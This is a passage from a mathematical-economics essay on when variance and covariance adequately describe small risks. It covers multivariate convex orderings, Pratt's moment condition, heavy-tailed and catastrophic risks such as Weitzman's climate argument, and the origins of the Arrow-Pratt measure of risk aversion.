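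Multiplying both standard deviations by ten multiplies Σ by 100. For the first person at correlation 0.5, the formula then gives 1.5, but the exact figure is 3.48. The formula evaluates H at zero loss, and the exponential curve bends much more sharply over this wider range. How small a risk must be for the formula to be accurate therefore depends on how fast the Hessian changes.

### When the mean is not zero

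If Y has mean m, the gradient term survives, and E[YY′] is Σ + mm′ instead of Σ:

E[v(Y)] ≈ g′m + ½ tr(H(Σ + mm′))

When a risk is scaled down, the variance term shrinks faster than the mean-loss term, so the mean loss eventually outweighs the variance. Suppose the player with 100 ducats pays a fee of half a ducat to enter a fair toss to win or lose 10. The fee adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the expected loss, and the variance adds the same amount. If the fee and the stake are both ten times smaller, the fee adds 0.0005 and the variance only 0.00005.

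This explains the odd-looking result that second-order stochastic dominance does not rank a toss to win or lose 1,000 ducats against a sure loss of 1 ducat. A player with 100 ducats could not cover a loss of 1,000. If both are scaled down by a factor of 5,000, the choice is between a toss to win or lose 0.2 ducats and a sure loss of 0.0002, and this player is almost exactly indifferent. At smaller sizes, the player prefers the toss.

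When the mean loss m is large but the scatter around it is small, expanding at m is better than expanding at zero. This gives E[v(Y)] ≈ v(m) + ½ tr(H(m)Σ), where H(m) is the Hessian of v at m.

### Which small risks are worse for everyone

For a single loss, the Hessian is the number v″(0), and anyone for whom it is positive ranks two zero-mean risks by variance once the risks are small enough. In the earlier example, X was a small chance of losing 3 ducats and Y was a fair toss for 1 ducat. Y has the higher variance, but a person with loss function exp(2y) − 1 finds X far worse. When the amounts at stake are a tenth as large, the same person has an expected loss of 0.0190 from X and 0.0201 from Y, and so finds Y worse, which matches the ranking by variance.

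Dominance still doesn't rank the smaller pair. Facing a tenth of a risk with the loss function v(y) is the same as facing the whole risk with v(y/10), which is also increasing and convex, so changing the scale never changes the dominance ordering. A person with the loss function exp(20y) − 1 finds the smaller X worse by the same amount as the first person did the original X. Each person agrees with variance at some scale, but no single scale works for everyone.

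What dominance does imply, at every scale, is a condition on covariance matrices. Let X and Y have zero means, and let D = Σ_Y − Σ_X. For any vector a, consider

v(y) = k(y₁ + … + yₙ) + ½(a′y)²

The function is convex, and if the outcomes are bounded, a large enough k makes it increasing over all of them. The linear part averages to zero for both risks, so

E[v(Y)] − E[v(X)] = ½a′Da

If Y is worse than X for everyone, this cannot be negative for any a, so D is positive semidefinite. The tangent-line argument for a single loss extends this result to unbounded risks with finite variances. Guéant proves that convex functions with bounded slopes are enough to make such comparisons in any number of dimensions.

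Conversely, if D is positive semidefinite, then tr(HD) ≥ 0 for every positive semidefinite H, so no risk-averse person prefers Y to X under the second-order approximation. The local ordering therefore depends on the whole covariance matrix.

Larger variances alone don't make D positive semidefinite. Let X have the covariance matrix of the two losses above, and let Y have variances 0.011 and 0.044 and covariance −0.01. Each of Y's losses has a higher variance than the corresponding loss in X, but Y's losses tend to offset each other. As a result, the person with exp(y₁ + 0.5y₂) − 1 has a lower approximate expected loss from Y (0.006) than from X (0.015). The third person in the table has a higher approximate expected loss from Y (0.0094) than from X (0.0038).

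Any single number, such as the total variance or the variance of the sum, would rank this pair, and that ranking would be wrong for one of these two people. *Environmental Noise Variability in Population Dynamics Matrix Models* also concludes that no single number can replace the convex orderings, because they leave some pairs unranked.

### An exact formula for normal risks

A normal risk with zero mean and covariance matrix Σ has the same distribution as the sum of n independent normal risks, each with covariance matrix Σ/n. One can add these pieces one at a time. Suppose that the pieces so far have produced a loss of x. The next piece is small, has zero mean and is independent of x, so the Taylor argument applies with x in place of zero. On average it adds about ½ tr(H(x)Σ)/n to the expected loss. The error in each step shrinks faster than 1/n, so the total error disappears as n grows,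 provided that v does not grow too fast. The sum becomes an integral:

E[v(Y)] = ½ tr(H̄Σ), where H̄ = ∫₀¹ E[H(√λ Y)] dλ

The risk √λ Y has covariance matrix λΣ, so it grows from zero to the full risk Y as λ goes from 0 to 1, and H̄ is the average Hessian over that range. The formula has the same form as the approximation, but it is exact for a normal risk of any size.

In the example with the standard deviations multiplied by ten, E[H(√λ Y)] is exp(1.5λ) times the Hessian at zero. The average of exp(1.5λ) for λ between 0 and 1 is 2.32. Multiplying this by 1.5, which is half the trace of the Hessian at zero times the covariance matrix, gives the exact expected loss of 3.48.

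The same argument works between two normal risks with equal means. If the covariance matrix moves in a straight line from Σ_X to Σ_Y, then

E[v(Y)] − E[v(X)] = ½ tr(H̃D)

where H̃ is the average Hessian along that path. A convex v has a positive semidefinite Hessian everywhere, so H̃ is positive semidefinite too. If D is also positive semidefinite, the right-hand side cannot be negative. Together with the condition in the previous section, this gives a complete answer: among normal risks with equal means, Y is worse than X for every risk-averse person exactly when Σ_Y − Σ_X is positive semidefinite. The size of the risks doesn't matter.

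*Multivariate convex orderings, dependence, and stochastic equality* (1998) established necessary and sufficient conditions for the normal case. Jourdain and Pagès (2024) give a proof in a few lines in *Convex comparison of Gaussian mixtures*. If D is positive semidefinite, it is a covariance matrix, so one can add independent normal noise with covariance matrix D to X. Y has the same distribution as X plus this noise, so it is worse than X for every risk-averse person.

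### Other groups of people

The trace formula also shows how the comparison depends on the set of loss functions. Each set allows certain Hessians H, and Y is worse under every loss function in the set only if tr(HD) is at least zero for all of those Hessians. Arlotto and Scarsini (2009), in *Hessian orders and multinormal distributions*, proved this for any distributions and showed that the means must also be equal. For normal risks, these two conditions are also sufficient.

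Yin (2019), in *Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions*, worked out what it amounts to for several groups, assuming equal means.

| Loss functions | Hessians allowed | Condition for Y to be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Positive semidefinite | D is positive semidefinite |
| Convex in each loss separately | No negative entry on the diagonal | No variance is lower, and all covariances are equal |
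| Supermodular | No negative entry off the diagonal | All variances are equal, and no covariance is lower |
| Directionally convex | No negative entry anywhere | No variance or covariance is lower |

A supermodular loss function describes someone for whom one kind of loss never makes another kind less harmful. The first two people in the correlation table fit this description, but the third does not. Neither of the first two prefers a higher correlation. The supermodular ordering is more useful than the convex one for the many economic questions that concern only how losses depend on one another, with the distribution of each loss held fixed.

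### Elliptical distributions and unequal means

The exact formula extends to elliptical risks, which include normal risks and the heavier-tailed Student t distributions. An elliptical risk is a uniformly random direction multiplied by an independent random length R, then stretched by a fixed matrix and shifted by a fixed vector.

Yin compares two elliptical risks with the same distribution of R. If R has a finite second moment and v is smooth and does not grow too fast, the difference in expected loss is the difference in means times an average gradient, plus half the trace of D times an average Hessian. The distribution used to average the Hessian differs from that of the risks. It follows that, as with normal risks, when the means are equal, Y is worse for every risk-averse person exactly when D is positive semidefinite. Yin credits this result to earlier work and offers the identity as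 a simpler proof.

When the means are unequal, the sufficient and necessary conditions differ. If Y has at least as high a mean in every component and D is positive semidefinite, Y is worse for everyone with an increasing convex loss function. Conversely, if Y is worse for all of them, Yin could show only that the means are ordered this way and that D is copositive, which means that a′Da is at least zero for every a without negative entries. This is weaker than positive semidefiniteness, which also covers a with mixed signs. The condition is limited to nonnegative weights because a convex function of a weighted total is sure to be increasing in every loss only when no weight is negative. *Generalized Location-Scale Mixtures of Elliptical Distributions* (2021) makes this point for a wider family and also gives a sufficient condition for the ordering there.

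If the correlation in the running example rises from 0 to 0.5, D has zeros on the diagonal and 0.01 elsewhere. Then a′Da is 0.02a₁a₂, which is never negative for non-negative weights but is −0.02 for the weights 1 and −1. With equal means, the third person in the table prefers the higher correlation, so there is no dominance. If the more correlated risk also has higher mean losses, the conditions above don't settle whether everyone finds it worse. Yin notes that the literature had no necessary and sufficient condition even for normal risks, and gives one for the special case where some vector z with only positive entries satisfies Dz = 0. *Hessian and increasing-Hessian orderings of multivariate skew-elliptical random vectors* (2023) studies the same kinds of ordering for skewed versions of elliptical distributions.

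### Where covariance matrices are not enough

Outside these families, Y can have a much larger covariance matrix than X without being worse for everyone. Pinelis (2025), in *Does the Convex Order Between the Distributions of Linear Functionals Imply the ...*, gives an example using a triangle whose corners are the loss pairs (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (2, 2). X is equally likely to be the midpoint of each side. Y is each corner with probability one sixth and the centre (1/3, 1/3) with probability one half.

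X and Y have the same means, and Σ_Y is twice Σ_X. By Popoviciu's 1965 inequality, every weighted total of Y's two losses is at least as risky as the same weighted total of X's. But under the increasing convex loss function max(0, y₁, y₂), the expected loss is 0.67 from X and 0.50 from Y.

Guéant gives a geometric argument for why Y is not worse than X for everyone. If it were, Y would be X plus noise that averages zero given each outcome of X. But X always lies on the edge of the triangle, and Y never leaves the triangle. Zero-average noise added at the midpoint of a side can therefore only move along that side, so it can never reach the centre, where Y is half the time.

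The loss function max(0, y₁, y₂) has kinks, so it has no Hessian at some points. If a loss function is smooth and its Hessian at the common mean is not zero, Y has the higher expected loss once both risks shrink far enough towards that mean, because its covariance matrix is twice the other's.

The problem remains even when both distributions are unchanged by rotation. Guéant constructs pairs of such risks, X and Y, in every dimension from two upwards. Every weighted total of Y is at least as risky as the same weighted total of X, yet not every risk-averse person finds Y worse. In these pairs, the random length R has a different distribution for X than for Y, which is why Yin's result requires the same R for both risks.

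When both risks have finitely many outcomes, one can test for noise of this kind with a linear programme. The unknowns are the probabilities of moving from each outcome of X to each outcome of Y. Pinelis's pair gives 12 unknowns and 13 equations, some of them redundant.

*Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) considers classes of risks that satisfy certain moment bounds. For each dimension, it defines the smallest multiple of a benchmark risk that is worse than every risk in the class. This multiple may be infinite. The benchmark is a standard normal vector multiplied by an independent random factor.

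Mixtures of normal risks, a common model of markets that switch between calm and turbulent periods, show how far dominance can depart from variance even for a single loss. Suppose a loss is normal with zero mean, and its standard deviation is 1 half the time and 3 the other half. Its variance is 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. Jourdain and Pagès proved that this mixture is worse than a normal risk with zero mean exactly when the normal risk's standard deviation is at most 2, the average of the two. The normal risk is worse than the mixture only when its standard deviation is at least 3, the larger of the two.

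When the normal risk's standard deviation is between 2 and 3, neither risk dominates the other. At 2.1, the normal risk has a lower variance than the mixture, but it is worse for someone who minds only losses above zero, with an expected loss of 0.84 against 0.80.

With several losses, the first condition becomes a requirement on the standard deviation of every weighted total. Jourdain and Pagès showed that this condition is necessary for the mixture to be worse, but they needed additional assumptions to prove that it is sufficient. In 2026, Guéant proved that it is sufficient in every dimension for mixtures of two normal risks with zero means.

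## How small must a risk be before variance describes it?

Bernoulli's Petersburg merchant can lower the variance of his loss by finding a safer route or by dividing the goods among several ships. Only dividing the goods makes the approximation from the Hessian and the covariance matrix accurate.

The merchant owns 5,043 rubles besides a cargo worth 10,000, and he has logarithmic utility. For a small risk, his premium is approximately half the variance divided by his average wealth. The table compares this formula with the true premium for three shipments. In the second, only 5 ships in 10,000 sink. In the third, ten ships each carry a tenth of the cargo and sink independently of one another.

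| | One ship, 5 in 100 sink | One ship, 5 in 10,000 sink | Ten ships, 5 in 100 sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4,750,000 | 49,975 | 475,000 |
| Premium from the formula | 163 | 1.66 | 16.3 |
| True premium | 300 | 3.22 | 17.1 |
| True premium ÷ formula | 1.84 | 1.94 | 1.05 |

The safe route has about a tenth of the variance of the ten-ship plan, yet the formula gives only about half the true premium for the safe route, because a sinking, however unlikely, would still cost the merchant two thirds of his fortune.

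### Three meanings of "small"

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied premiums for small bets in 1952. Joseph Kadane and Gaia Bellone examine this work in their essay *De Finetti on Risk Aversion* (2009). De Finetti treated a bet as small when all its outcomes lie in a short interval around zero. The variance approximation improves as the interval shrinks.

Ewald (2026) describes an argument by the economist Christian Gollier, who multiplied every outcome of a fixed risk Y by a number k and let k tend to zero. At k = 0, the premium and its first derivative in k are both zero, and its second derivative is the variance of Y times v″(0)/v′(0). The formula therefore becomes exact in the limit.

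Pratt put his condition on moments. He assumed that the third absolute central moment is "of smaller order than" the variance. For risks with zero mean, this means that the ratio

E|Y|³ / V(Y)

tends to zero along the sequence of risks. The ratio is an amount of money. It is the average size of the outcomes when each one counts in proportion to its contribution to the variance. Measured from the mean loss, it is about 9,050 rubles for the merchant's original voyage, 9,990 for the safe route and 1,215 for the ten ships. The safer route lowers the variance a great deal and slightly raises this ratio.

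De Finetti's small bets satisfy Pratt's condition, because E|Y|³ is at most δV(Y) when no outcome exceeds δ in size. Gollier's small risks also satisfy it if the third moment is finite, since multiplying a risk by k multiplies the ratio E|Y|³/V(Y) by k. Pratt's condition also covers the merchant who divides his cargo among more and more ships. The ratio tends to zero, even though he might still lose everything and no plan is a scaled copy of another.

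### How large the error can be

Taylor's theorem turns Pratt's ratio into a bound on the error. If the third derivative of v is at most M in size over the whole range of outcomes, the quadratic approximation to v(y) is wrong by at most M|y|³/6. Averaging over a zero-mean risk gives

|E[v(Y)] − ½v″(0)V(Y)| ≤ M·E|Y|³/6

Dividing the error by ½v″(0)V(Y) gives the relative error, which is at most M/(3v″(0)) times Pratt's ratio. The same bound holds for a vector of losses if |Y| is the length of the vector and M limits the third derivative of v along every straight line.

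For the player with 100 ducats who tosses a coin for 10, M is 2/90³ and E|Y|³ is 1,000, so the error is at most 0.00046, or 9% of the formula's 0.00500. The actual error is only 0.000025, because the cubic terms for winning and losing cancel in a fair toss. When a risk combines a rare large loss with frequent small gains, the cubic terms for the gains are too small to offset the one for the loss.

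Some risks have no finite third moment, and some loss functions have no third derivative. A different bound handles both. By Taylor's theorem, v(y) equals v′(0)y + ½v″(z)y² for some z between 0 and y, so the error depends only on how far v″ strays from v″(0). Choose a size δ that separates small outcomes from large ones. Let ω be the largest change in v″ within δ of zero, let B be its largest change over all outcomes, and let s be the share of the variance that comes from outcomes larger than δ. Then

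|E[v(Y)] − ½v″(0)V(Y)| ≤ ½V(Y)(ω + B·s)

If v″ is continuous, ω is small whenever δ is. So if v″ is also bounded, the formula is accurate when nearly all the variance comes from outcomes so small that v″ hardly changes among them.

Pratt's condition implies this one, because s is at most E|Y|³/(δV(Y)). The two are equivalent when a single bound limits the size of all outcomes, but they differ for heavy-tailed risks. A Student-t loss with three degrees of freedom has variance 3 and an infinite third absolute moment, so Pratt's ratio is infinite at every scale. But as the loss is scaled down, the share of the variance from outcomes larger in size than any fixed δ tends to zero. The formula is then exact in the limit for someone with the loss function ln(1 + exp(y)) − ln 2, whose curvature never exceeds ¼.

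### A loss that becomes rarer without becoming smaller

Ewald constructs a sequence of risks that isolates the trouble with the safe route. Each risk is a loss of a with probability p and otherwise a gain of ap/(1 − p), which makes the mean zero. As p tends to zero, the variance, which is about a²p, tends to zero as well, and so does every other moment. Even so, the true premium divided by the approximate premium tends to

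2(v(a) − v′(0)a) / (v″(0)a²)

The probability cancels from the ratio. The numerator contains the height of the loss curve above its tangent line at a loss of a, and ½v″(0)a² is the quadratic estimate of that height. Making the loss rarer scales both premiums down together, but it doesn't change the error of the Taylor polynomial at a, which is far from zero.

For exponential utility with risk aversion c, the loss function is exp(cy) − 1. Writing x for ca, the limit becomes

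2(exp(x) − 1 − x)/x²

Replacing x with −x makes the same calculation work for a rare gain of size a offset by a small, nearly certain loss, as with a lottery ticket sold at its average payout.

| x = ca | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss: true premium ÷ formula | 1.44 | 3.57 | 11.4 |
| Rare gain: true premium ÷ formula | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The formula understates the premium for a rare loss and overstates it for a rare gain. For small x, the limiting ratio of the true premium to the approximate one is close to 1 + x/3, so for a rare loss with x = 0.1 the true premium is only about 3% higher.

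The table shows the convergence for c = 1 and a = 3. The last column uses a fair coin toss with the same standard deviation as the rare loss in that row.

| Probability of losing 3 | Standard deviation | Formula | True premium | True ÷ formula | True ÷ formula, fair toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.976 | 1.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0455 | 0.150 | 3.29 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.00450 | 0.0160 | 3.54 | 1.00 |
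| 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.000450 | 0.00161 | 3.57 | 1.00 |

As the variance falls, the formula gets better for the toss and worse for the rare loss.

Ewald wrongly concludes from this that Pratt's condition ordinarily fails, and gives normal risks as an example. Pratt had added in brackets that the third absolute moment is ordinarily of order σ³, where σ is the standard deviation, and Ewald takes the remark as an admission of failure. But σ³ is of smaller order than σ² as σ tends to zero. For a normal risk, E|Y|³ is 2√(2/π)σ³, or about 1.6σ³ (Ewald's figure is half that, which doesn't affect the conclusion). Dividing by the variance leaves about 1.6σ, which tends to zero, so normal risks satisfy the condition.

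The rare loss violates this condition because its third absolute moment is about aσ², so the ratio of that moment to the variance tends to a, not 0. Ewald's example therefore shows that Pratt needed a condition of this kind, but it does not contradict his result. Ewald writes that the example "should not be interpreted as evidence against the approximation itself".

The formula can also be accurate by coincidence for a risk that breaks the condition. Suppose 38% of a risk's variance comes from a rare loss of a and 62% from a rare gain of the same size. For a person with ca = 1, the formula's errors on the loss and the gain cancel almost exactly, but for a person with ca = 3, the true premium is still about 1.6 times the approximate one.

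Ewald's other objection is that Pratt carried one Taylor expansion to second order in the risk and the other only to first order in the premium. Under Pratt's condition, the term he dropped is negligible because the premium is proportional to σ², which makes that term of order σ⁴.

### Do short horizons make variance adequate?

Gouriéroux and Lee argue that choosing by mean and variance suits the short run, with forecasts updated often, because the risk of a price change generally grows with the length of the period. Their argument is about the size of the variance, and whether a short period also makes Pratt's ratio small depends on how prices move.

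In a diffusion, the price moves continuously and randomly. Over a short time dt, the change is approximately normal with variance s²dt, where s is the volatility. The third absolute moment is then about 1.6s³dt^(3/2), and dividing it by the variance gives a Pratt's ratio of about 1.6s√dt. This ratio tends to zero as the period shrinks, which supports using variance to describe risk over short periods.

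A jump, by contrast, becomes less likely over a shorter period but no smaller. Suppose that a loss of size a occurs at random, λ times a year on average, and that a steady gain of λa a year keeps the mean at zero. Over a short time dt, a loss occurs with probability of about λdt. The variance is λa²dt and the third absolute moment is about λa³dt, so the ratio of the third absolute moment to the variance is about a, however short the period. This is Ewald's rare loss with p = λdt.

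Many models of prices combine diffusion and jumps. Suppose a diffusion has a variance of 1 a year, and a loss of 3 ducats strikes once in ten years on average, offset by a steady gain. The total variance is 1.9 a year, so for a person with exponential utility and c = 1, the formula gives a premium of 0.95 ducats a year. The true premium is 2.11, of which the diffusion contributes 0.5 and the jumps contribute 0.1 × (exp(3) − 4), or 1.61.

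In this example, the true premium is 2.2 times the formula's over a day, a year or a century, so shortening the horizon doesn't change the relative error for this person. Movements in separate periods are independent, so the expected value of exp(Y) over two years is the square of its value over one. Its logarithm, which is the true premium, therefore grows in proportion to time, as does the formula's premium. Without the jumps, the formula would be exact at every horizon.

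Whether variance describes the risk of a jump depends on the jump's size relative to the range over which the loss function is nearly quadratic. If price jumps never exceed a tenth of 1/c, an investor can rely on variance at any short horizon. Frequent trading helps only if the investor can act before the full loss occurs, which is impossible during a jump.

In his own theory, Ewald models uncertainty with Brownian motion, which excludes jumps. He shows that the initial premium per unit of time is exactly half the risk aversion times the variance per unit of time. He then extends the analysis to payoffs that depend on the Brownian path in more complicated ways, such as B² − h, where B is the movement up to time h. This payoff has mean zero and variance 2h², so its risk builds up more slowly at first than that of B. Its fourth moment is 60h⁴, which is 15 times the squared variance. When the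 fourth moment is at most a fixed multiple of the squared variance, the third absolute moment is at most of order σ³, so payoffs of this kind meet Pratt's condition. Ewald recovers the usual formula for a broad class of them.

### When the expected loss is infinite

Gollier's method of scaling a fixed risk needs the expected loss of utility to be finite, and for some risks it is infinite at every scale. Suppose a person has exponential utility with risk aversion c and faces a Student-t loss Y with more than two degrees of freedom. The probability density of a large loss y falls only as a power of y, while exp(cy) grows faster than any power, so the average of exp(cY) is infinite for every positive c. Multiplying the loss by a positive k only replaces c with ck, which is still positive. The person would therefore pay any amount to avoid a millionth of the risk, but the formula gives a tiny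 premium because the variance is finite.

Real losses usually have a limit, such as a person's total wealth. The next table is for a person with c = 1 and a Student-t loss with four degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 0.14 ducats and limited at various levels.

| Largest possible loss | Chance that the limit applies | True premium | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 in 100 million | 0.0114 | 0.0100 |
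| 20 | 2 in a billion | 0.77 | 0.0100 |
| 30 | 4 in 10 billion | 8.4 | 0.0100 |
| None | – | Infinite | 0.0100 |

The choice of limit has no visible effect on the variance. With a limit of 10 ducats, the variance formula gives nearly the right risk premium, but with a limit of 30 ducats the true premium is over 800 times the formula's. Almost all of that premium comes from outcomes too rare to expect in a lifetime of observation.

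*Premium Calculation for Fat-Tailed Risk* (Gay, 2005) describes a standard insurance pricing rule in which the premium for a claim X is ln(E[exp(cX)])/c, where c is the insurer's constant absolute risk aversion. For small c, this is close to the mean claim plus ½c times the variance. But if the claim has a power-law tail, the premium is infinite however small c is, even when the variance is finite.

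Gay applies the rule to claims that have moments of all orders, but that condition is not quite enough. A lognormal claim X, whose logarithm is normally distributed, has finite moments of every order, yet the average of exp(cX) is infinite for every positive c. We can ask how well the variance describes this average only if the average is finite for some positive c.

Gay replaces the exponential loss function with a power of the claim, X^(α+1), which grows slowly enough to have a finite average for many heavy-tailed claims. The premium is the average of X^(α+1), raised to the power 1/(α + 1). In one of his examples, the claims have infinite variance and a mean of 4.00, and a mildly risk-averse insurer charges 4.39. A more risk-averse insurer has a higher α, which makes the average infinite for thinner tails, so it would have to refuse some classes of claim.

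The premium in this example is finite even though the variance is infinite, and the same can happen when large gains make the variance infinite. For the loss function exp(cy) − 1, no gain can be worth more than 1, so a risk with limited losses has a finite expected loss, however large its gains. In portfolio theory, the economist Paul Samuelson and others had derived mean-variance approximations for returns with finite moments. Ohlson (1977), in *Quadratic Approximations of the Portfolio Selection Problem*, weakened their conditions and derived quadratic approximations for returns whose means and variances are infinite.

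### Catastrophes with unknown variance

Heavy tails may arise even when the underlying risk is normal, if nobody knows its variance. The economist Martin Weitzman built an argument about climate policy on this point. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers a society with constant relative risk aversion η, which means that its utility is a power function of consumption (or a logarithm, if η is 1). Let G be the growth in the logarithm of consumption between today and about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage. The amount of consumption that society would give up today for one more certain unit in the future is proportional to

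E[exp(−ηG)]

A fall in growth is a loss, so this is again the exponential function of a loss. If G is normal with known mean μ and known standard deviation s, the average is exactly exp(−ημ + ½η²s²), and risk enters only through the variance term, ½η²s².

Weitzman then supposes that people must estimate s from n observations. They start from a prior that favours no particular scale and update it by Bayes' rule. Averaging the normal distribution over the remaining uncertainty about s gives a Student-t distribution, whose degrees of freedom increase with n. The expected value of exp(−ηG) is then infinite, however large n is.

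This looks paradoxical because a Student-t distribution with many degrees of freedom is almost the same as a normal one. With 100 degrees of freedom, its variance is only 2% higher. Weitzman explains that as the degrees of freedom n increase, the Student-t density approaches the normal density at every fixed point, but not uniformly. For any finite n, there is a point in the tail beyond which the density follows a power law and the exponential grows faster than the density shrinks. Data cannot settle the matter because people, by definition, observe few catastrophes.

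To show that the tail might matter in practice, Weitzman pooled 22 studies of how much the planet warms when atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. After adding a rough allowance for greenhouse gases that warming would release from soils, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The theoretical result does not depend on them, and they matter only for whether a policy-maker should worry about that result.

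An infinite value cannot guide a decision, so Weitzman also limited how bad a catastrophe could be. He used a parameter like the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in the risk of death, but for the end of civilisation. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on this parameter. He concluded that a simulation of climate damage must include outcomes very far into the tail before its average is credible.

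William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had raised an important point about the choice of probability distributions. But he found that the conditions for an infinite loss are limited and exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he again stressed that the result depends on particular assumptions about both uncertainty and preferences.

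In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck argued that it makes little sense to assume that marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption, rises without limit as consumption falls to zero, as it does with a power utility function. Combined with a fat tail, this assumption implies that society should give up close to 100% of its output to reduce emissions. Pindyck argued that this implication disappears once marginal utility has a ceiling, and that a thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

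The Student-t example shows how that can happen. With losses limited to 10 ducats, the heavy-tailed risk has a premium of 0.0114, so it is better for this person than a normal risk with a standard deviation of 0.2, whose premium is 0.02. With a limit of 20 ducats, the heavy-tailed risk is worse. Pindyck's ceiling removes the infinity, as Weitzman's own parameter does, but someone still has to choose its height, and over part of the range that choice matters far more than the variance.

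In his reply, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular mathematical form. He described the problem as a race in the tail between falling probabilities and rising damages. This version of the argument withstands the criticism because it doesn't need an infinite expectation. If damages rise nearly as fast as probabilities fall, rare outcomes account for most of the average damage, and the second-order approximation misses most of it.

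### An approximation for large risks

Some risks, such as the merchant's single ship, are too large for the formula even though their expected loss is finite. Watt and Gunby (2021), in *A new approximation for the risk premium with large risks*, propose a replacement based on risk-neutral probabilities. They multiply the probability of each outcome by the slope of the loss function there, then rescale the results to add up to one. This gives more weight to outcomes that leave a person poor. For the merchant, the risk-neutral probability of a sinking is 13.6%, although only 5% of ships sink.

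These weights use the slope at the actual outcomes, while v″(0) describes the curve only at zero. For small risks, they also agree with the usual formula, because the mean loss under the new probabilities exceeds the ordinary mean loss by about v″(0)/v′(0) times the variance, or twice the approximate premium.

Watt and Gunby report that their approximation needs no more information than the standard one, appears to be much better for large risks, and may be better even for fairly small ones. Their evidence is theory and illustrative numerical simulations, so the approximation's accuracy has to be checked for each loss function and distribution. No method of this kind works for a Student-t loss under exponential utility, because the average slope of the loss function is infinite and the risk-neutral probabilities do not exist.

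## How did the expansion become a measure of risk aversion?

The second-order approximation gives an expected loss in utility, whose units are arbitrary. To compare people's risk aversion, one has to convert the loss into money, as a risk premium π.

### The premium for a small risk

Take a risk Y with zero mean and variance σ². For a person with wealth w, the premium satisfies

E[u(w − Y)] = u(w − π)

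Now expand both sides around w. The left side works out in the same way as E[v(Y)]:

E[u(w − Y)] ≈ u(w) + ½u″(w)σ²

On the right, one term is enough for risks that meet Pratt's condition on moments:

u(w − π) ≈ u(w) − πu′(w)

Setting the two equal and solving for π gives

π ≈ ½A(w)σ², where A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w)

Economists call A(w) absolute risk aversion, or the Arrow-Pratt measure. In terms of losses it equals v″(0)/v′(0), so the formula is the expected harm, ½v″(0)σ², divided by v′(0), the harm from one more ducat lost. If the risk has a mean loss of m, the same steps work around w − m, with A evaluated there.

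For logarithmic utility, u′(w) is 1/w and u″(w) is −1/w², so A(w) is 1/w. Someone with 100,000 ducats has an A of 0.00001 per ducat. A fair coin toss to win or lose 10,000 ducats has a variance of 100 million, and the formula gives a premium of 500 ducats. The exact premium is 100,000 − √(110,000 × 90,000), or 501. If the stake is 50,000 ducats, the formula gives 12,500 and the exact premium is 13,397.

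### Why the second derivative is not enough

Risk aversion comes from the curvature of u, so the sign of u″ shows whether a person dislikes risk. The size of u″ also depends on the arbitrary scale of u, but dividing u″ by u′ cancels the scale.

Comparing second derivatives can even rank people's risk aversion in the wrong order. At 100,000 ducats, the second derivative of √w is about 79 times as large as that of ln(w). Yet A is 1/(2w) for the square root and 1/w for the logarithm, so the person with square-root utility would pay only about half as much to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 10,000 ducats, 251 ducats instead of 501.

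Absolute risk aversion, A(w), still depends on the currency because it is a rate per ducat. Multiplying it by wealth gives relative risk aversion, wA(w), which is a pure number. If a risk is a proportion of wealth, the premium as a proportion of wealth is about ½wA(w) times the variance of that proportion. Relative risk aversion is 1 for logarithmic utility and ½ for square-root utility at every level of wealth.

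### De Finetti, Pratt and Arrow

Bruno de Finetti used the ratio in a 1952 Italian paper, in the form of an amount of money, λ = −2u′(w)/u″(w). He found that a small fair toss to win or lose h is as bad as a sure loss of h²/λ. Since λ is 2/A(w) and the toss has variance h², this is the same formula, half of A(w) times the variance. For the person with 100,000 ducats and logarithmic utility, λ is 200,000 ducats, so a toss for 10,000 costs 100 million divided by 200,000, or 500 ducats. De Finetti also discussed the case where the ratio is the same at every level of wealth, which makes utility exponential.

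The economist Mark Rubinstein wrote in 2006 that de Finetti had anticipated Pratt and Arrow by more than a decade. *De Finetti on Risk Aversion*, by Kadane and Bellone, checks that claim and corrects some minor errors in de Finetti's work.

Pratt published his derivation of the premium in 1964. According to Ewald, Kenneth Arrow developed the approximation independently. Arrow's version appeared in lectures published in Helsinki in 1965, and he reprinted a revised version of the first lecture in *Exposition of the theory of choice under uncertainty* (Arrow, 1966).

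Arrow started from the odds that a person demands. Jargalsaikhan (2010), in *The measure of risk aversion*, a thesis that works through the main results in this field, sets out the argument. Suppose that someone can bet h ducats and wins with probability p. The person is indifferent to the bet when

u(w) = p·u(w + h) + (1 − p)·u(w − h)

Expanding both utilities to second order cancels u(w) and leaves 0 ≈ (2p − 1)h·u′(w) + ½h²u″(w), so that

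p ≈ ½ + ¼A(w)h

A therefore measures how much better than fair the odds must be, per ducat at stake. The person with logarithmic utility and 100,000 ducats needs a 52.5% chance of winning to accept a bet of 10,000, and the formula gives the same figure to one decimal place. For a bet of 50,000, the formula gives 62.5%, while the exact figure is 63.1%.

Arrow used A to study how much an investor puts into a risky asset rather than a safe one. Let X be the gain on each ducat invested in the risky asset instead of the safe one. The first ducat adds u′(w)E[X] to expected utility, so if the average gain is positive, every investor with a smooth utility function buys some of the risky asset, and A affects only how much.

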